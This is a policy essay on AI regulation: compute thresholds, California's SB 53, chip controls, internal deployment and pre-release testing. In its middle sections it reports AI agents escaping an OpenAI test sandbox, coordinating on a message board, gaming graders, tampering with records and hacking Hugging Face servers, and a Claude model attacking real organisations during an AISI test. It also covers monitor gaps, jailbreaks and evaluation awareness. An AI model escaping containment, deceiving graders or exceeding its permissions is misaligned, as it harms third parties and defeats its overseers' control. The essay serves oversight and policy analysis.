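Model expansion means training a small model first, then adding parameters and training it further. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, enlarges it to 400 billion parameters, and trains it on 5 trillion more tokens. The two stages take 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 1.8 × 10²⁵ in total. This is half the compute of the earlier example, although the final model is the same size and has processed the same amount of text. An inspector would overestimate the compute if they knew only the final size and the amount of data, and would underestimate it if they counted only the second stage.

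The remaining route is to use more computing power when the model is running, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in a model that makes repeated attempts. Better accounting of compute can narrow the other routes, but no count of training compute will include work done after training, so a regulator has to address this one by monitoring use.

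### What Anthropic's figures mean for SB 53

The best evidence yet that frontier models can fall below a legal threshold came from Anthropic in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

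*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes training done after pretraining. Most of the year's Claude models therefore seem to fall below California's threshold even under SB 53's broader count, which also includes that later training.

Anthropic itself probably remains covered, because training a single model above the line makes a company a frontier developer. The word "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply on LessWrong that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were trained with computing power above the line. Anthropic's revenue is also far above the $500 million a year that makes a company a "large" frontier developer, with heavier duties.

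The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025), a think tank, explained that even for large companies, most of SB 53's requirements apply only to models that exceed the compute threshold. For instance, the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model doesn't apply to a Claude model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, however capable it is. Anthropic may still publish the same information voluntarily.

The models below California's threshold are false negatives only if they are dangerous enough to deserve the duties, and Kaplan's figures can't show whether they are. But SB 53 was meant to cover frontier models, and some of those now seem to fall outside its definition. The figures also show how hard it is for outsiders to check which models the law covers. The Carnegie Endowment relied on outside analysts when it stated that only a few models exceeded the threshold in 2025, and Anthropic has now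 said that such estimates of its own models were too high.

European law can handle this better. A Claude model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations still meets the AI Act's presumption, and the EU can directly designate a smaller model that poses systemic risk, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out.

### Is a cheap filter good enough?

Defenders of compute thresholds never expected them to identify dangerous models precisely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that larger training runs produce more capable models and that many capabilities, such as automated hacking, can be used for good or harm. It recommends that regulators use compute as a first filter, update the threshold as the technology changes, and add other measures. A threshold spares small developers an expensive assessment and can apply before a dangerous capability appears.

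Sara Hooker argues, in Ansari's summary, that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute doesn't always bring more risk. The relationship also changes with how people use a model. Ansari goes further, saying that training compute doesn't determine capability at the frontier, but still recommends compute thresholds as a preliminary screen.

The two sides thus agree that compute should not be the only measure. It matters more whether a regulator can examine a model that the compute threshold misses. If every further test applies only to models above the threshold, a model that it wrongly excludes will never be examined, however good those tests are. Kaplan's figures are therefore a stronger argument against a law like SB 53 than against one that also lets officials designate models directly.

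Updating the threshold is also easier in Europe, where the European Commission can revise it without a new act of Parliament. California legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust SB 53's scope. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* approves of the law's limited scope but says its value depends partly on whether California keeps updating the definition of a frontier model.

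### Regulating the company instead

Another option is to choose which companies to regulate and apply the duties to everything they build. The Carnegie Endowment (June 2025) argued for this, suggesting a trigger such as a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute. A company cannot escape such a rule by training one model more efficiently. The rule can also cover internal research and security, which don't belong to any particular model.

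SB 53 includes a revenue threshold for companies, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million during drafting. This threshold is an additional condition, so it narrows the law's reach. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell would avoid the heavier duties, however large its models were. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several more signs of size, including $1 billion in capital raised for AI, $500 million in yearly research spending and 500 staff working on AI. It also has a separate capability requirement.

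A spending threshold would clearly identify today's leading developers. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and related infrastructure in 2023, and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If the threshold were $500 million a year, Anthropic would have been below it in 2023 but would now pass it in about five days. A margin this wide makes disputes about coverage unlikely. However, a small, efficient developer could spend far less than the leaders and fall below the threshold with a model that is nearly as capable.

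Measuring capability would catch that developer, but only once there is a model to measure. Kaplan's article discusses a possible intermediate measure, pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. But it leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan concludes that a limit based on loss would need other measures to compensate for its drawbacks.

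California law has sensible criteria for choosing among these triggers. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The table applies the timing and verification criteria to each trigger.

| Trigger | Can the firm tell before training? | Can an outsider verify it? | What it tends to miss |
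|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, approximately | Not independently at present | Efficient models; heavy computing during use |
| Revenue | Yes, from last year's accounts | Yes, if auditors check the accounts | Well-funded laboratories with few sales |
| Research or compute spending | Usually | Partly, since firms can classify costs differently | Small, efficient developers |
| Measured capability | No | Yes, with access to the model | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |

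None of these does well on every criterion. The most reasonable arrangement is probably to cover all the models of companies that spend heavily on AI, keep a compute threshold for newcomers, and let a regulator designate capable models that neither rule covers. The largest companies would have to do some paperwork on harmless models, but they have the resources to do it.

California may come to depend less on where it draws the line for frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of companies among the early decisions that will shape how SB 53 works for years. Later the same month, the Governor of California published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow if the legislature adopted them (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

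### Checking the customers of cloud providers

Regulators can also act through the companies that supply computing power. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to make US cloud providers identify customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could also keep records, verify what customers report, protect models from theft and cut off customers who break the rules.

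Having computing suppliers check their customers works best for training, because a customer who rents thousands of chips for months is easy to notice. California's *SB 1047*, vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to have procedures for checking such customers. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers, according to CSIS, so neither requires suppliers to make these checks.

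Customer checks would add little for a company that trains in its own data centres, but they could be more useful for finding developers that regulators don't already know. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Most of the rest surely goes to ordinary work, but a regulator who watches only the famous laboratories would not see any of it.

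A customer could also split a training run among many small clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Progress in distributed training, which links separate clusters over a network, threatens the first condition. Regulators could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by monitoring smaller ones. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, though a competent adversary might disguise them. Each of these measures would put more ordinary users under surveillance.

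### Controlling exports of chips

Export controls restrict who can buy advanced AI chips. The United States limits their sale to China, which can slow developers whom no American regulator could inspect or fine. The controls don't make any model safer, so they reduce harm only if the developers they slow would have caused more harm than those who stay ahead.

One recent comparison suggests that Chinese developers have less computing power to work with. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This is consistent with export controls working, but two data centres are too few to compare the two countries, and without the controls Huawei might have built fewer chips while its customers bought more from Nvidia.

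Even a real gap of this size would delay a capability more than prevent it. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, reaching a given capability would take a fourteenth of the compute after about a year and a half. Developers with more chips benefit from the same progress and can stay ahead, so the value of the delay depends on how governments use the time.

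Smuggling shortens the delay. A buyer can order through a company in a third country, or promise that the chips will stay in one data centre and then ship them elsewhere. Seizures and prosecutions cover only the smugglers who got caught, so we can't tell from them what share of shipments gets through. Even a small share may matter. If smugglers tried to move 29,000 H100s and officials stopped nine in ten, the remaining 2,900 could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A developer may also be able to rent chips abroad without importing any, and only a check on cloud customers would detect that.

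### Finding out where chips are and what they compute

Every threshold in force depends on figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to verify these figures or discover undisclosed training runs.

Locating a chip is the simpler problem. A trusted server can send the chip a message that only this chip can sign, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within one thousandth of a second must come from within 150 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and signs the messages elsewhere, so the chip must resist tampering.

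It is harder to tell what a chip is computing without reading its owner's data. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a way to do this from electricity use. Training repeats the same step, so a site's power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm, which a detector can look for. The researchers set their detector to raise a false alarm in 1% of simulated cases with no large training run. At that rate, an inspector who checked 1,000 sites with no such run would get about ten false alarms per weekly check. An operator who wants to hide training can vary the length of the steps at random, or run other work at the same site so that training makes up less of the total power use.

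How good the tools must be depends on where governments set the limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them set thresholds, and would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The strictest would also regulate training from 10²² operations and clusters from 16 H100s. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Inspectors would have to find equipment that fits in a single rack and uses so little electricity that the surrounding building's use could easily hide it.

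Simulations also avoid a problem that inspectors would face at a real site. To set the alarm level, inspectors need power records from periods when they know nobody was training a model, or artificial records generated from the ones they observe. An operator that wants to hide training has an incentive to supply misleading records.

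## What can regulators see of models still inside the company?

A regulator may learn from a compute threshold that a model exists, but not what the company does with it before release. Most product law does not require companies to report this. A carmaker, for example, can crash prototypes on its own track, and the public is in little danger until the car is sold. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that AI law likewise assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that the risk comes from outside users, so legal duties can begin when the product reaches the market. Release also makes a product visible, because customers complain about it and researchers and competitors examine it.

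Companies can use frontier AI models internally for months before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*), and OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have used newer models internally first. Employees often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let a model change the company's code or launch training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Anthropic's chief executive has said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code (cited in Kwon and Casper). When models help to build their successors, a mistake inside the company can affect products that will not reach customers for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) warned that companies would use their most advanced systems internally first and that this use appeared to be ungoverned.

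There are still reasons for regulation to begin at release. Inside the company, the users are employees, whom the developer can identify and discipline, and a duty attached to every experiment would slow down safety research along with everything else. Both reasons hold only while the model stays inside the company.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, so that the results would reflect the models' own abilities. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells.

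The agents looked for the answers instead of solving the tasks. They got out of the isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because it might have held solutions. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The test was part of the cause. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

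| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs leave messages for one another and reach the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they let it continue | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service; they shut it down and fix it, and testing resumes | OpenAI's incident responders |
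| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

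Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. According to Dubach, it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When the alert came on 19 July, the agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen activity on it in May. If a regulator had asked those leaders for a full account in early July, even honest answers would have been incomplete.

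OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, covered most internal coding work and many training runs, but not these tests. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) cites an OpenAI employee as saying that the company did not monitor the evaluation system by default. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had studied the incident by then, so the estimate may overstate how well the July version would have worked.

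The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the message board and worked together for days to make the test's scorer accept their cheating. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

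METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI decided what it covered. The researchers concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. Their report therefore explains the agents' behaviour in detail, but not why staff let a test continue on 27 June. The public has only OpenAI's account of that, and Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal duty to publish it.

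### Why California did not require a report

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The four kinds of incident in the text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), include unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". The Hugging Face hack was arguably a loss of control, but it injured nobody, and the immediate damage was limited.

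The fourth form, which does not require injury, covers a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, provided that this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Whether the agents' behavior qualifies is arguable. They were in an evaluation, but it was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. They did try to tamper with records of their work, though OpenAI replies that these attempts never altered the logs its graders and monitors see, and that nearly all of them aimed to fool automated graders, not people. A regulator who found that there had been deception would still have to decide whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law provides no way to measure that.

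Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That reading of the text is defensible, but it means that a law intended to give the state warning of loss of control did not require a report of an event that OpenAI itself called a "warning shot".

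Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, says the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, but that the governor signed a weaker one after lobbying by OpenAI and others. Mackenzie Arnold of the think tank LawAI told Booth that the two states had set the reporting threshold so high that companies would report only the most serious incidents.

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its broader predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident and says that people who dismissed the concerns behind it as science fiction were wrong. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI says mandatory audits could have been under way by now. Newsom's office responds that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. Two members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission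 Local that they had no regrets, and Khanna would rather have a federal AI safety institute regulate AI. According to its text, SB 53 was also kept narrow to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants SB 53 strengthened.

Wiener's side of the argument about reporting is stronger, but it is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the hack. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, but OpenAI already could, and its staff chose not to on 27 June. If OpenAI had been required to report the break-in, the state would have learned of it only after the company made the connection on 20 July, one day before the public found out. A broader definition would have helped in July only if it had also covered the near misses in May and June.

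California still has some power to act on the incident. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Violating either requirement carries a penalty of up to $1 million, even if no incident was reportable. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack.

### Does the AI Act exempt research?

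The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had requested information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the inquiry to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

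Formal proceedings could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The European Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service". Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers either company's incident, since both occurred during tests. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

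Scholars also disagree about how far the exemptions go. Kwon and Casper call the scientific exemption narrow and point out that the Act covers systems a company puts into service for its own use. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers internal use. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* explains that the exemption for earlier testing does not extend to tests in real-world conditions. The agents acted on real systems, but OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, and it is unclear whether an accidental one counts.

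The exemption may also apply differently to the two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol is a commercial product, and if it was on the European market by July, OpenAI can hardly say the tests came before release. OpenAI was never going to release the research model, so if testing it doesn't count as putting it into service, the exemption could cover it for its whole life. The European Commission would then have a stronger legal case over GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the research model did more of the damage.

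### Ways to find out sooner

California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have changed anything. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

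About eight weeks passed between the first sighting in May and OpenAI's disclosure, so the whole episode could have begun and ended between two quarterly summaries. A summary of catastrophic risks might also have left out events that staff considered minor. A report at the end of June could have been more useful if it had been required to list plain facts, such as which tests ran without monitoring and how often agents had reached the internet without permission, though someone at the state would still have had to recognize why those facts mattered.

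Regulators could also require notice before a large training run. The evidence for this comes mainly from other industries. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies must give the US Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols before they begin testing. With advance notice, a regulator would have known in the spring that OpenAI's research model was coming, which it could not have learned from a rule triggered by release. But the notice couldn't have described the model's behaviour. OpenAI found that the model probed its surroundings more as training went on, after any notice would have been sent.

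Security standards would have addressed the cause more directly. When Booth wrote about the incident in July, no law governed the security of internal deployments. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased parameters from theft, which does little to keep an agent from escaping. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, contrasted OpenAI's test environment with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. Complete disconnection would probably have prevented the hack, but it would make many tests slower and less realistic. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network warned that even the best containment might not be enough for future models.

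OpenAI later measured how often its models attacked surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and control software of OpenAI's commercial products. This evidence comes from one company and one test, and a developer has to turn off some safeguards to measure the most a model can do. Monitoring can stay on during such tests because it need not limit the model. A standard requiring monitoring in every test where a model can act on other systems would have covered ExploitGym and might have given OpenAI a day's warning.

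A warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, responders correctly traced an alert to the agents but let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Regulators could make such a rule binding, though its effect would depend on which alerts count as most severe.

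Resident inspectors could look for problems that nobody reports. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data. The closest equivalent in AI is the visit by METR and Redwood Research, in which three qualified people learned a lot in six days. The visit took place after the hack, so it is evidence that outsiders can explain an incident, but it doesn't show whether they can prevent one.

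In July, an inspector with access to OpenAI's incident records might have connected the May sightings with the 27 June alert. This is speculative, because OpenAI's own staff failed to connect them, but an inspector would have had no product schedule to protect and a duty to ask why testing was about to resume. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a less intrusive proposal, in which independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and could run the models involved. That would have filled the gaps in August's account but would not have changed what happened in July.

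Whistleblower protection depends on employees knowing about a problem, and in this case some did. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A large developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. If a worker shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

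But the act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A researcher who came across the message board in May might not have qualified, and would have had trouble showing that messages between agents amounted to a catastrophic danger. California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of legal violations, but it isn't clear that OpenAI had violated any law by then. The attorney general must publish the first anonymised figures on reports under SB 53 in 2027. Until then, there is little evidence of whether employees use the act.

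Compulsory monitoring combined with a duty to pause is the best supported of these options, though the evidence is thin. It would also have worked even if nobody outside OpenAI had understood the events in time. An inspector could then check that the monitors were running.

### Measuring internal use and testing definitions

SB 53 calls for developers to review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but it doesn't define the word. Researchers could help by finding measures that a company can calculate from its own logs and an inspector can check. Candidates include the number of hours agents run, the share of those hours with monitoring, the share with safeguards switched off, the number of agents that can change code or start training runs, and the time between an alert and a decision to stop or continue. Internal systems change constantly, as Kwon and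 Casper stress, so a figure from one day in the quarter could be misleading. Researchers could first try these measures on OpenAI's records. If the results looked no different in May and June than in uneventful months, a regulator would gain little from collecting them.

Legislators could also test their definitions on past events before enacting them. The Decoder reports that METR has collected 44 cases in which a large developer's agents escaped from a test, fabricated results or did something their users did not want. Several lawyers could independently apply each proposed definition to all 44, using only what the company knew at the time. The wording would need work wherever they disagreed. They should also apply each definition to a sample of routine software faults, because one that covers every serious incident along with thousands of trivial ones would overwhelm the office that reads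 the reports. The 44 cases include only incidents that somebody noticed and documented, so even a definition that covered them all could miss other kinds.

They should also ask when each definition would first have applied to the Hugging Face incident. A definition that applied only once agents broke into another company would have required a report no earlier than 11 July. One that covered unauthorised internet access by an agent would have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in.

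## Can tests before release tell a regulator whether a model is safe?

Regulators would like to use evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs, as OpenAI does with ExploitGym, because release is a developer's last chance to change a model before the public uses it. How far they can do this depends on what a test measures.

A capability test measures the most a model can do when somebody tries hard to make it succeed. A tendency test measures what the model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get past the refusals, filters and monitors that protect a model from misuse.

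| Test | Typical question | What a regulator wants to conclude | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model break into a well-defended network? | It cannot do severe harm, even in the wrong hands | Testers may not have found the best way to use the model |
| Tendency | Does it break into systems that are outside its task? | It will behave well in ordinary use | Bad behaviour may be rare, or may vanish when the model suspects a test |
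| Safeguards | Can a determined user get it to help with an attack? | The public cannot reach the dangerous capability | Attackers may find methods that the testers did not |

A test showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability would be the most useful result. A model that cannot break into networks poses no danger of that kind, even if it has harmful tendencies and weak filters. If a model has the capability, a regulator has to rely on tests of its tendencies and safeguards, which are harder to interpret.

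### Success proves more than failure

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, spent five months building a simulated company network, or cyber range, called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier cyber ranges, it contained no weak path for models to find. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's security authority, reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

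*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Twelve runs are enough to be informative, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed in all 12 less than 5% of the time.

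The result is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. Still, the models can clearly compromise a network of this kind under these conditions.

A failed test does not show that a model lacks a capability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, which also tested the model, concludes that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". A regulator with only that report might have thought hardened networks were safe from this model. The two organisations' reports don't contradict each other, because the targets differed and the organisations may not mean the same thing by "hardened". A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and the next tester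 may raise it.

A model can fail a test because of poor instructions, unsuitable tools or too little time, or because it deliberately holds back. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. To account for limited token budgets, AISI plots a model's progress through an attack against the number of tokens it has used. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the test has not found the model's limit.

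A model's name may not identify which version somebody tested. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an older range, The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck, but the later version also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a range that no model had solved before.

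OpenAI's rule for cyber risk allows for this uncertainty. Roughly, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. While GPT-6 Astra was in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule this level out because early results were so strong. A regulator could likewise assume that a model has a dangerous capability until a serious attempt to make the model show it has failed. Some harmless models would then face unnecessary restrictions, but developers would have a reason to test thoroughly.

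A high score can also mislead if the model has already seen the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions. Remembered answers raise a score and faulty marking lowers it, so nobody could tell from the score alone whether it was too high or too low.

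Newer tests lose their value in the same way. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memorization of the older flaws may explain part of the gap, and the recent flaws may also be harder. Either way, a regulation that named the original ExploitBench would now require a test that cannot distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a better model.

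### What a thousand clean trials can show

Tests of tendencies and safeguards have a statistical problem, because the failures that matter may be rare. Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and that a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

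(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a tester sees no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials). If people use the model ten million times a day, a 0.3% failure rate means 30,000 failures a day, and the tester can't rule that out.

The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But to bring the upper bound down to one failure a day, the tester would need to run about 30 million trials without a failure, which is as many times as the public would use the model in three days.

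The trials must also be independent, and often they aren't. A tester may write 100 scenarios and run each ten times. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 1,000 trials contain only 100 independent observations, and the upper bound rises to about 3%, or 300,000 failures a day.

Real use also differs from the test, and a larger test would not solve that problem. The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of what people will do with the model. Suppose instead that 1% of real use involves a kind of task the tester never thought of. Then 100,000 uses a day fall outside the test, and the tester can't put an upper limit on their failure rate, however many trials of other tasks the model passes.

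Random sampling therefore suits common and fairly mild failures, such as wrong answers to ordinary medical questions. To find rare and severe failures, testers do better to create situations in which the model is likely to go wrong. This is much more likely to find a failure than random sampling, but it doesn't show how often the failure would occur in normal use.

Testing safeguards is always a search of this kind, because misuse involves an opponent. In OpenAI's cyber tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks (requests written to get around a model's rules), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at the higher refusal rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success.

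Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the developer. An attacker who finds a working jailbreak can reuse and share it. A developer can notice a user who keeps trying, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. OpenAI also reruns the jailbreaks that earlier testing found, according to its safety overview for the model. These repeat tests can confirm that old weaknesses are still fixed, but they can't find new ones. A regulator would learn more from how many hours a skilled team needed to find a new jailbreak than from the percentage of old ones the model refused.

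### Models that suspect a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. This matters most for tendency tests, which are supposed to predict what a model will do when nobody is testing it.

AISI saw this problem in an accident during one of its own tests. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and safeguards off to measure the model's capability. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on.

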